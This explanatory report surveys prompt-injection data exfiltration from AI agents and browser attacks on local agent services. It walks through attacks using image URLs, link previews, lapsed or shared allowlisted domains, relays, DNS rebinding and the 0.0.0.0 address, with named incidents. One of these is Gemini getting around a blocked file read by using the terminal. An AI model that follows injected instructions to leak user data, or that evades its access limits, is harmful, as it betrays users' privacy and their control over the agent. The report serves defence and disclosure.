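# Security of AI agents that fetch web content or expose local services

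## How web requests can leak data and how web pages can reach local programs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening a web page or running a command. This creates two security problems. First, an agent that opens web addresses can send private data to a stranger, because anyone who gets text in front of the model can try to make it include that data in an address it requests. Second, an agent service that accepts connections only from the user's own computer can still receive commands from a stranger, because any web page open in the user's browser runs its code on that computer. Both attacks use ordinary features of the web and don't require a stolen password or broken encryption.

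### One stream of text

The language model inside an agent reads text and predicts what comes next. It handles the text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and the text available to it at any moment is its context. The model cannot open a web page itself, so ordinary software around it does that. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured request to fetch an address or read a file. The model pauses while the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and either makes another tool call or answers the user.

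When a user asks an agent to summarize an article, the model's context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the article, and perhaps some of the user's files or notes from earlier conversations. The developer and the user are supposed to have authority over the agent and the article's author is not, but the model receives all their text in one sequence. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening". If the article contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the user, which is known as prompt injection. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) explains that models are vulnerable because they follow plain-language instructions, which is also what makes them useful, and cannot reliably rank those instructions by who wrote them.

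Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely stopped SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no place for such a barrier, because they don't distinguish commands from data and only predict the next token. His example is a recruiter's screening system that reads a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application.

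Developers can still make the attack harder by training models to put the user's instructions first, labeling fetched text as data, or scanning it for suspicious wording. David C accepts that some of these techniques reduce the risk but thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Willison argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

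### What a web request carries

A manipulated model does little harm if it has no way to pass on what it knows. Opening a web page gives it one. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues use this harmless address to show the parts that can hold data:

`https://www.example.com/aa/bb?var1=foo&var2=bar`

The opening `https` is the scheme, which sets the rules for the connection. The host name, `www.example.com`, comes next. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address of a machine. The path segments `aa` and `bb` usually identify a page on that machine. The parameters follow the question mark, and each has a name and a value. Here `var1` has the value `foo`, and `var2` has the value `bar`.

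To open the address, a browser or an agent looks up the host name, connects to the server and sends it the path and parameters. The server therefore receives "aa", "bb", "foo" and "bar" before it replies, even if it replies with a blank page or an error. These values don't have to be page names. Whoever composes the address can replace "foo" with a customer's name or the title of a confidential document.

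The owner of the server can collect the data without special equipment by reading the server's log, since websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026). HTTPS hides the full address from eavesdroppers along the way, but *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (Miessler, 2015) warned that the receiving server often records it anyway. The user may notice nothing, because an application can make the request in the background while it loads an image or a link preview (the title, text or image that an application fetches automatically when a link appears). Exfiltration is the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. Egress is any network request that leaves the system running the agent, whether or not it does harm.

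Secrets end up in web addresses even without an attack. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,094,475 public addresses from security scanners, web archives and text-sharing sites in early 2025. They flagged 12,331 potential leaks in the addresses or the pages behind them, including 26 live password-reset links and 83 API keys, the codes that let one program use another's service. In samples checked by hand, 10% to 15% of the flagged items in most categories were false alarms. The count can't be used to estimate leaks across the whole web, because the team searched partly among payment, login and document-sharing sites. The study did not cover agents, but it does show that an address can remain available after the visit it was made for, in places its sender never intended.

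Software designers treat fetching as harmless partly because web standards class GET, the type of request normally used to open a page, as "safe". According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, this means that the client is not asking the server to change anything, so browsers can load pages in advance and search engines can crawl the web. The server may still keep a log, however, and a "safe" request does not protect secrets that the client puts in it.

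Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2*, a post by the company's browser team, counts opening an address with a query string (the part after the question mark) as a "write", because it sends content from one site to another. For data theft, that is a better description than "read". Some services also store the data for the attacker. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison noted in January 2026 that Google Forms will store data it receives in a plain GET request.

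### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can read private data, takes in content that an attacker might control, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker's text can then direct the agent to look up private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the agent then either has no private data to leak, never reads the attacker's instructions, or has no way to send the data out.

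GitHub's official tool server, one of Willison's examples, combined all three parts of the trifecta in a single tool. It could read private code as well as issue reports on public projects, which outsiders can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which an attacker could use to carry the private material out. Web fetching is therefore only one of many ways for data to leave, but it is an awkward one because the same tool brings in untrusted text and sends out addresses, which can contain private data. An agent with a general fetching tool and access to a folder of private notes has the complete trifecta.

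Of the three capabilities, Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest to remove. Access to private data is often the reason for having the agent, and untrusted content is hard to keep out of anything that reads email or web pages. By June 2025 he had seen such attacks in more than a dozen products, the earliest being ChatGPT in April 2023. In nearly all of them, the vendor promptly closed the particular channel used, but the model remained as easy to manipulate as before.

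Norm Hardy described the underlying fault in 1988, long before today's language models. His paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, which turned source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it checked the compiler's permission to write there, which the compiler had.

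Every component had worked as its programmers intended. According to Hardy, the compiler was serving two parties and had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was acting for. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the billing file, which the user did not have.

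An agent fits the description closely. It is allowed to use the network and read the user's files, and a web page that can do neither gets the agent to do so on its behalf. Lan and colleagues argue that, unlike in the classic case, the uncertainty is more about what the user meant than about whom the deputy serves, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish a request to fetch a page from instructions in the page. David C goes further and calls models "inherently confusable". He would put the limits outside the model, for instance by reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

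### Why a local service is not out of reach

A browser can also be a confused deputy, because it runs on the user's machine, has access that outsiders lack, and executes code written by strangers. This matters for agents because many of them include a local service, a program that accepts connections on the user's machine, such as the control server through which the user gives the agent orders.

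The name localhost refers to the computer a program is running on, and its usual numerical address is 127.0.0.1. Traffic to that address, called loopback traffic, never leaves the machine. A port is a number that distinguishes the services running on one computer. When a developer binds a service to localhost, other machines cannot reach it, even those on the same office network. This is a sound precaution, but programs on the same machine, including the browser, can still connect. A script in a web page can make the browser send a request to localhost on a chosen port, though some browsers now ask the user first. The service receives that request as a local connection.

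Browsers separate websites by origin. *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port, so the `http` and `https` versions of one site count as different origins. The same-origin policy generally stops a page from reading responses from another origin, but it generally lets the page send requests there, because links between sites depend on such requests.

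This asymmetry makes cross-site request forgery possible. A page sends another site a request that causes harm even though the page cannot read the response. Browsers let pages send GET requests and POST requests (which web forms use to submit data), but they require the receiving site's consent for some other request types and for custom headers. A local service that accepts and acts on any well-formed POST request will therefore act on one from a hostile page.

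A local service can defend itself by checking two headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a request. The Origin header gives the origin of the page that made the request, and the Host header gives the host name the request was addressed to. The browser sets both, and a script in the page cannot change them, so the service can refuse any request whose Origin header contains an unfamiliar site.

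Checking the Origin header only works for requests from browsers, because other programs usually don't send the header, or can fake it. The check identifies which website is using the browser. To identify the person or program making a request, a service must also require a password or some other credential.

WebSockets make the Origin check more important. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a page and a server, useful for an agent's control panel because both sides can send messages at any time. Schneider's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* explains that the same-origin policy does not restrict WebSockets, so any page can try to open one to any server. If the server accepts, the page can send commands and also read the replies, which cross-site request forgery does not allow. Fette and Melnikov's *The WebSocket Protocol* (2011), the original standard, says that a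 server meant only for certain sites "should" verify the Origin header, which in internet standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. A developer who leaves out the check will probably not notice, because the service still works for its legitimate user.

### DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding can bypass even the rule against reading another origin's responses. It works because an origin contains a host name, but the browser connects to a numerical address, which the owner of the name chooses.

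A DNS rebinding attack begins when a user opens a page on a domain that the attacker owns. The browser looks up the name and loads the page from the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that the same name points to 127.0.0.1. When a script in the page next sends a request to its own site, the browser may look the name up again and connect to a service on the user's machine. The scheme, host name and port are unchanged, so the browser treats the request as same-origin and lets the script read the response. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DNS Rebinding?* attributes the weakness to the separation between DNS and the browser's origin checks, which lets the attacker get past the same-origin policy without breaking it.

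*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, a 2009 Stanford study by Jackson, Barth and colleagues, calculated that an attacker could hijack 100,000 internet addresses for less than $100. It also showed that DNS rebinding gets round firewalls, since the connection starts from a browser already behind them. Browser defences have changed a good deal since then, so the estimate is dated, but the mismatch between names and addresses remains.

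A local service can detect a rebinding attack from the Host header. The browser copies the host name from the address that the page requested, so a rebound request arrives with the attacker's domain in this header, where a legitimate request would have "localhost" or 127.0.0.1. The service can refuse any request whose Host header is not on an allowlist of permitted values. HTTPS would also hinder the attack, because the local service could not present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, but developers often run local services without HTTPS.

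### The Model Context Protocol

Much of the recent history of these attacks involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. The project's own examples include access to calendars, local files and company databases. Use has grown quickly, and the main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of people or servers downloading the kits must be far smaller.

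MCP increases the risk of data leaks mainly by making it easy to combine tools. A user might install one server that reads email and another that makes web requests. Each is reasonable alone, but together they create the lethal trifecta in a combination that no vendor designed or tested. Willison criticizes the protocol for encouraging users to mix tools this way.

Whether a web page can attack a local MCP server depends on how the agent communicates with that server. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes an arrangement in which the agent's software starts the server itself and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, a direct channel between the two programs. This channel has no port for a web page to connect to. An MCP server can also run as an independent process that accepts web requests, and if it does so on localhost, every browser technique described above becomes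 relevant.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that governs such servers, requires a server to check the Origin header on incoming connections and refuse requests whose Origin is invalid. It recommends, but does not require, that servers authenticate callers and bind only to localhost when running locally. These measures are meant to guard against DNS rebinding from remote websites. The MCP project's development kit deliberately leaves a gap in the Origin check by accepting requests without the header, because MCP clients outside the browser do not send one. The kit therefore also offers a Host check, which the MCP documentation recommends particularly for localhost servers that lack authorisation or HTTPS.

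### Two assumptions about trust

A web page can steer the agent that reads it, and the agent's next request can carry data away. Lan and colleagues trace the problem to designers who treat the web as "a passive, read-only resource". That assumption was close enough to true for people using browsers, who do not usually obey instructions buried in an article and rarely put their own secrets into web addresses.

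The attacks on local services exploit the assumption that a connection from the same machine comes from someone trusted. This assumption made sense when computers ran only programs their owners had chosen to install. It fails whenever a browser runs a script from a site the user has never visited before. The mistake is more dangerous with an agent's control server, which may accept commands to read files and run programs.

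## Leaks through images, link previews and approved domains, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots could leak data through image addresses before most of them could open web pages, as security researchers Roman Samoilenko and Johann Rehberger showed in 2023. A chatbot usually writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which can include an image by giving its web address. When the application converts the reply into a web page and displays it, the user's browser fetches the image without a click. That request includes any private data that a manipulated model has put in the address.

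Displaying a reply could send a request to a destination that the model had chosen, but the applications treated replies only as something to look at. Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT used an image one pixel wide, which was almost invisible to the user. Willison (2023) explained in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that the attack relied on a web page that secretly added instructions to any text the user copied from it. The user then unknowingly pasted those instructions into ChatGPT.

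Rehberger's attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat did not require the user to paste anything, because Bing Chat could read the page the user had open. *Bing Chat*, a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a comment or advertisement on a page could take over the conversation. The model then summarised the page and the conversation, added any passwords it found, and put the result into an image address. Rehberger had the model wait a couple of turns before leaking anything, to show that the attacker also controlled the timing.

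### Microsoft's list and OpenAI's check

Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI a day later. Microsoft acknowledged it and began work on a fix. OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI's formal decision on his report was "won't fix" (Embrace The Red, *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*). Anthropic fixed the same leak in its chatbot Claude while ChatGPT was still vulnerable (Embrace The Red, *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*).

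Microsoft's fix relied at least partly on a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the browser enforces. Bing Chat's policy allowed the page to load images from only four hosts, all of them Microsoft's own. Rehberger's earlier attacks stopped working, though he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else. He originally wrote that Microsoft notified him of the fix on 15 June 2023, but he later dated it to May, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

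The browser enforces a content security policy, so even if an attacker has thoroughly manipulated the model, the browser will not load an image from a host that isn't on the policy's list. Outsiders can also read the policy and judge it. Bing Chat could use a very short list because it mostly needed to show images from Microsoft's own servers.

OpenAI introduced a different method in December 2023. ChatGPT's web page sent each image's address to an OpenAI service and displayed the image only if the service classified the address as safe. This let ChatGPT keep displaying images from the wider web and gave OpenAI a central record in which to look for attacks. The day before the check appeared, Rehberger had stolen a consenting user's conversation details in a live demonstration.

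He tested the check that morning and published the results in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI had not disclosed its rules, and he could not work them out. Of 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, the service approved nine and rejected the rest. Each approved address could stand for one character, so a series of image requests could still spell out a short word. Stealing data this way would be slow and conspicuous, but the check had still let requests through to a third party's server.

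The iPhone app didn't have the check. OpenAI had left each application to check whether an address was safe, so each needed its own update. Rehberger suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every application, and limiting the number of images in a reply. He presented more ways to bypass the check at Black Hat Europe in 2024. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later explained that it approves exact addresses its crawler has already found on the public web.

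### Link previews

A rule about images protects the application that displays the reply. But many people talk to agents through Slack, Discord, Teams or Telegram, which automatically fetch a link whenever they generate a preview of it.

In August 2024, Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that link previews could leak data from chatbots. According to its documentation, Slack previewed all links by default, including those in messages posted by apps. An attacker who could get text in front of a Slack chatbot could therefore make it post a link containing part of the conversation, which Slack would fetch immediately. Willison (2024), in a post of the same title, noted that Discord also generated previews and said he hadn't thought of this route before.

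With a link preview, the attacker no longer needs the user to click the link. The preview also changes which computer makes the request. In Rehberger's test, the server log showed that the request came from Slack's own preview program, so a content security policy in the user's browser would have had no effect. A firewall around the agent would not have helped much either, since the only traffic passing through it was an ordinary message to Slack.

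Slack had two settings that let developers turn off previews for messages their apps posted, but an app was exposed if its developer didn't know about the settings or left them unchanged.

In February 2026 PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, examined how widespread the problem had become. For *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, it set up a public website where people could test their own combination of agent and messaging app. The site logged each preview request and the data sent with it. Participants could then report which agent and app had produced a log entry, or that a combination had made no preview.

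OpenClaw, an agent that had recently become very popular, was exposed when used through Telegram with its default settings. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents), Slack and Discord among the other affected platforms. The volunteers chose what to test and described their own setups, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of agents leak this way. They do show that the weakness Rehberger described for Slack was present in several large products eighteen months later.

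Both the agent's maker and the messaging company can fix this. PromptArmor says the messaging company should offer a preview setting, and the agent's maker should use it or let the user choose. It also wants messaging apps to let people turn off previews for a single chat or channel, which would protect conversations with agents while keeping previews everywhere else.

Where a setting to turn off link previews already exists, the agent's maker seems better placed than the messaging app to prevent the leak. The maker knows that a model wrote the message, whereas Slack or Telegram may be unable to tell its link from any other, and previews of links that people post are mostly harmless. PromptArmor confirmed that turning off previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings stopped the leak. But it advised users to make the change, which meant editing a configuration file. PromptArmor reported no change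 to the default and no response from OpenClaw's developers or Telegram.

### Domains that companies had approved

Blocking every outside request would stop these leaks, but it would also stop much of what people want agents to do. Many companies instead use an allowlist of approved domains, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat. From 2025 onwards, researchers repeatedly found approved domains through which data could still leak.

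**Salesforce.** Companies use Salesforce to track customers and sales leads, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents that can search those records. Salesforce also offers a public form, Web-to-Lead, that turns anyone's enquiry into a record. The research group Noma Labs put instructions in such an enquiry. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, collected the email addresses of other leads and wrote them into an image address. Paganini (2025) reported in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* that Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10.

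Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it still approved a domain that Salesforce had once used and whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain, so the browser enforced the policy correctly and still sent the data to Noma's server. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, Noma thought the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the policy.

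Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected its policy. It also stopped its agents from producing links to addresses outside a separate allowlist called "Trusted URLs". The Hacker News (2025) reported that the patches covered both Agentforce and Einstein agents. Enforcement began on 8 September 2025, more than two weeks before Noma published its findings. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, each customer's administrators had to add the outside domains that their agents needed or risk losing service.

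Neither list dealt with the hostile text itself. In April 2026, the OECD incident database entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) recorded new leaks that Capsule Security had found in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The hostile text again entered through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft both released patches.

**Superhuman**, an email application with an AI assistant, had a content security policy that approved docs.google.com. Google controls that domain, but it also hosts Google Forms there, and anyone can create a form. Google Forms stores data from a plain GET request, so an image address pointing to the attacker's form was enough to submit the user's email as a response.

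The attack in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One message in the inbox contained the attacker's instructions, and the attack worked even if the user had not opened it. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single reply, and in another test it obtained parts of more than 40 emails. It also found that Superhuman's web search could open any address, so the Google route was unnecessary there.

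PromptArmor reported the flaws to Superhuman on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. It released more fixes on 18 December and, after further findings, on 11 January 2026. The two companies disclosed the flaws publicly the next day.

The Google Forms route turned up again within months in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that an update called "Codex for Everything" had extended to tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a hostile email made Codex display an image whose address sent other emails to the attacker's form, with no approval step. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026. The platform that handles OpenAI's bug reports confirmed it on 14 May, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published a week later.

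OpenAI had announced its stricter address check for ChatGPT that January. PromptArmor did not say which checks Codex was using, so it is unclear whether one failed or was missing. Rehberger had already raised the possibility that a check could be missing when he reviewed OpenAI's. He expected that some OpenAI developers might not know about it, a problem he had often seen in his own work.

Google's code editor Antigravity came with a browser that its agent could operate and a default list of approved domains the browser could visit. The list included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, but an attacker could use it to collect data that the agent leaks.

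PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which the researchers hid instructions in tiny print in an online programming guide. When a user gave the guide to Antigravity, Google's Gemini model collected code and passwords from the user's project and sent them to Webhook.site. The default settings blocked Gemini's file-reading tool from opening the file that held the passwords, but Gemini read it through the terminal instead. This attack required the user to have enabled the browser, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not.

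Google responded mainly with a warning about the risk of data theft, which Antigravity showed new users when they first opened it. PromptArmor did not file a report because Google had said that it already knew of such risks. Another researcher who reported a leak through images said that Google had classed it as intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix, which made it ineligible for a reward, as Willison noted. Google began publishing its list of known issues only after researchers had started sending in reports, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*.

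The warning relies on users to supervise the agent. PromptArmor found that implausible, since Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval. Even a user who is asked may not learn what they are approving. In June 2026, Odson and Morris got Antigravity to leak a planted key through an image (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026). The user had told it to follow a web page's instructions, which gave the attacker an unusual advantage. Antigravity asked permission to generate a "visual debug token" without naming the command it would run or the server that would receive the result, and the user approved.

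Webhook.site may still have been on the list in March 2026. Agentpedia reported that it was, but this unofficial guide is a weak source for a setting that Google can change at any time.

**Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains by default. The list included the address of Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which the company had good reason to trust. Software uses the API to send requests to Claude and can also store files through it.

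Customers use that interface through separate accounts, however, and a secret key sent with each request identifies the account. Willison reported that in January 2026 PromptArmor gave Cowork instructions containing an attacker's key. Cowork used that key to upload the user's files to Anthropic, so they arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them. A filter that looks at domain names cannot detect this, because the stolen files go to the same host as the agent's legitimate requests. It would have to check whose key each request carries.

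According to the news site Breached.Company, Anthropic responded by telling users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information". The site objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. The advice limits what an attacker can take but does not close the route used to take it.

### Redirects and relays

An approved site can also pass a request on to another site through a redirect, a reply that tells a browser to go to a different address. Many ordinary websites use redirects. If the agent's software checks only the first address, an attacker can use a link on an approved domain to send the agent to the attacker's own server. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. It also saw a problem with stricter lists, because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

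Software can counter redirects by checking every address along the way. That doesn't work against a relay, a server that fetches the other address itself, because the browser connects only to the approved domain and can't check the onward request. Microsoft's products provide two examples. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, describes a content security policy that approved Bing's image search, which accepts the address of a picture and retrieves it. An attacker could put stolen search results into that address, and Bing would send them to the attacker's server when it requested the picture. An entry by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, describes an email that made Copilot leak data through a Microsoft Teams proxy, another approved domain that fetched outside content.

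Applications often load outside images through their own servers, which act as relays. PromptArmor therefore advised Notion, the maker of a note-taking application, to make sure that its image server could not forward requests elsewhere.

### What approving a domain leaves open

A domain allowlist controls which host names an agent or browser may contact, but not who can read the data sent there. Noma could read the data because it had bought the domain name, and PromptArmor could read it because Google, Webhook.site and Anthropic all let members of the public receive data on shared domains. In all these cases, the software contacted only approved hosts.

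The lists still helped somewhat, since an attacker facing Bing Chat's four approved hosts had far fewer options than one facing no list. But an approved domain is only safe if its owner still controls it and no outsider can collect data there, either directly or through a service that forwards requests. Willison called finding such domains "a tricky proposition". It is harder with the domains people most want to approve, because the big document and storage services exist to let strangers share things.

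Customers who write their own lists of approved domains may not know about these risks. Salesforce's guide *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators how to approve outside sources so that an agent can show links to them. Its example is docs.google.com, the domain through which Superhuman's emails leaked. Salesforce's product may not have the same flaw, because a leak would also depend on whether it loads images from the domain. For Salesforce's settings, PromptArmor recommends forbidding images from an approved domain unless the agent needs them, and warns against broad entries that cover sites where the public can post content.

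### Images again, in Microsoft's Copilots

Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge the image leak, but the 2023 fix has proved hard to maintain in its later products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, SharePoint and other applications, can read a user's email, chats and shared documents. In late 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display small web pages within a conversation. Copilot removed ordinary images from these pages, but the browser still fetched other resources, such as background images and fonts.

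A content security policy should have limited those fetches as well. Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that the policy varied between host applications and was often very permissive. Some entries covered a Microsoft hosting service where customers control their own subdomains, and others contained what looked like the usernames of individual employees. The rules were looser for fonts than for images, and a font request can also carry data in its address. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and greeted Copilot, which found a private email and sent its contents to Rehberger's server.

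Rehberger also combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory. A hostile document could plant an instruction there that made Copilot leak passwords the user mentioned in later, unrelated conversations. He reported the main leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft paid him a reward in December and finished fixing the leak on 5 March 2026. It had dealt with the memory attack in the meantime. Rehberger concluded that a content security policy is not a reliable boundary for a product that runs inside so many others.

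In May 2026 Willison described a leak in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks on its own. Copilot Cowork could email its user without asking for approval. These emails could leak data even though they went only to the user's inbox, because they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the application displaying it fetched the images and sent those websites whatever data the manipulated agent had written into the image addresses.

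The leaked data could include download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service. OneDrive can create links that work without a further login, so an attacker who received one could fetch the whole file. Unlike the link preview attacks in Slack and Telegram, this attack required the user to open a message, but it is reasonable to open a message from one's own assistant. Willison's account does not include a response from Microsoft.

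## Model servers and developer tools exposed to web pages, 2024 to 2026

Images and link previews can leak private data from an agent. Web pages can also send commands to programs that developers run on their own machines. Developers often don't set a password for a program that accepts connections only from localhost. They assume that anyone who can connect is already using the machine, so a login would only slow down the legitimate user.

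Lumelsky (2024) reported in *0.0.0.0 Day*, written for the security company Oligo, that many local applications have no login and lack the random tokens that ordinary websites use to recognise forged requests from other sites. These applications also let callers change files and settings that a public service would guard. He cited Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, as a counterexample because it requires a token by default even on localhost.

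### Ollama

Ollama runs language models on the user's own computer and accepts requests from other programs through an API on localhost. In March 2024 the security consultancy NCC Group found that a web page could reach that API by DNS rebinding. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-28224 in the standard catalogue of publicly known security flaws. According to Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, rebinding could take as little as three seconds once the victim's browser had connected to the hostile site.

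The page could then use the whole API to chat with the models, delete them or overload the machine. It could also steal files by combining two legitimate functions. One builds a customised model and can include a file of the caller's choice from the disk, and the other uploads a model to an online registry that the caller also chooses. NCC Group used this method to make Ollama package a test file and send it to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

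Both functions worked as intended. Ollama was another confused deputy, because it used its own permission to read the file for a page that had none. Doussot noted that the attack would also work through a headless browser, which software controls without opening a window, so a web-scraping program could be a victim as well as a person browsing the web.

Ollama's developers wrote a fix on 8 March, the day they received the report, and released it in version 0.1.29 on 14 March. They later asked NCC Group to delay its advisory so that more users could update first. NCC Group kept to the planned date of 8 April, pointing out that the fix had been visible in Ollama's public code for weeks.

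NCC Group recommended encryption, authentication for services that listen on any network interface, and a check of the Host header. It warned against relying mainly on DNS filters that discard answers pointing to private or loopback addresses, because developers cannot know whether a given user has such a filter. Version 0.1.29 fixed the vulnerability in Ollama itself, but the problem returned in 2026 through another product, NemoClaw.

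### An address that browsers forgot to block

DNS rebinding requires the attacker to control a domain and change its address at the right moment. Oligo found a simpler method, reported it to the browser makers in April 2024, and published it that August as "0.0.0.0 Day".

Google was introducing Private Network Access, which would make Chrome stop public websites from contacting private addresses, including localhost. Chrome identified these addresses from a list that did not include 0.0.0.0. Internet standards prohibit 0.0.0.0 as a destination, but on macOS and Linux a request to it reaches the computer that sent it. Lumelsky set up a test server that listened only on 127.0.0.1, and a page from a public website reached it through 0.0.0.0. Windows was not affected.

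The page could not read the server's reply. Under cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a browser lets a page read a response from another origin only if the server allows the page's origin. For simple requests, the browser checks for this permission only after the server has received and acted on the request.

Oligo showed that one unseen request could be enough to attack a developer's machine running Ray, a system for spreading AI workloads across processors. Opening a web page on that machine gave the attacker control of a command line on it. Selenium Grid, which automates browsers, and TorchServe, which serves AI models, were open to similar attacks. All three had known weaknesses that users may have thought didn't matter for a copy running on localhost.

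A user reported the underlying problem to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in 2006, saying that public websites were attacking his home router through his browser. Mozilla's developers disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability, and the report was still open 18 years later.

Apple responded to Oligo by blocking requests to 0.0.0.0 in Safari's engine. Google planned to phase in a block between Chrome 128 and Chrome 133. Mozilla had no immediate fix for Firefox, though it changed the web standard that governs such requests. In June 2025, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) described Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox as still unpatched, but did not explain what had happened to Google's planned block.

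The number of sites that exploited the flaw is hard to determine. Chromium's counters showed that 0.015% of websites contacted 0.0.0.0. Oligo estimated from this that up to 100,000 of the world's 200 million sites did so, but 0.015% of 200 million is 30,000. Some of those sites may have contacted the address by mistake.

### MCP Inspector

In July 2025, the security company Tenable described a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The tool was being downloaded about 38,000 times a week at the time. Its interface is a web page, and a proxy on the developer's machine passes messages between that page and the MCP server being tested.

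Many MCP servers are local programs that have to be started with a command, and a web page cannot run one. The interface therefore sent the command to the proxy, which ran it without checking who had sent it. Before version 0.14.1, the interface sent no password or token, so the proxy could not distinguish it from anything else that sent a well-formed request. Tenable confirmed this with a command that only waited ten seconds.

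A developer running the Inspector could lose control of the computer by opening a hostile page, such as a blog post about MCP. A script in the page sent the proxy a request containing a command. The browser delivered the request because the proxy was on the same machine, and the proxy ran the command with the developer's privileges. The developer did not have to click on or approve anything. The attacker could then steal data, install a back door or try to reach other machines on the network.

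The proxy's CORS settings let every origin read its replies, and Tenable treated this as part of the flaw. Stricter settings would not have stopped the command from running, because it travelled in a simple GET request. They would only have kept the page from reading the reply.

The proxy also listened on all of the computer's network interfaces, not just localhost, so another machine on the same office network could send it commands without a browser. It did not check the Host header, which left it open to DNS rebinding. Oligo's demonstration reached the proxy through 0.0.0.0, the address Oligo had publicised ten months earlier.

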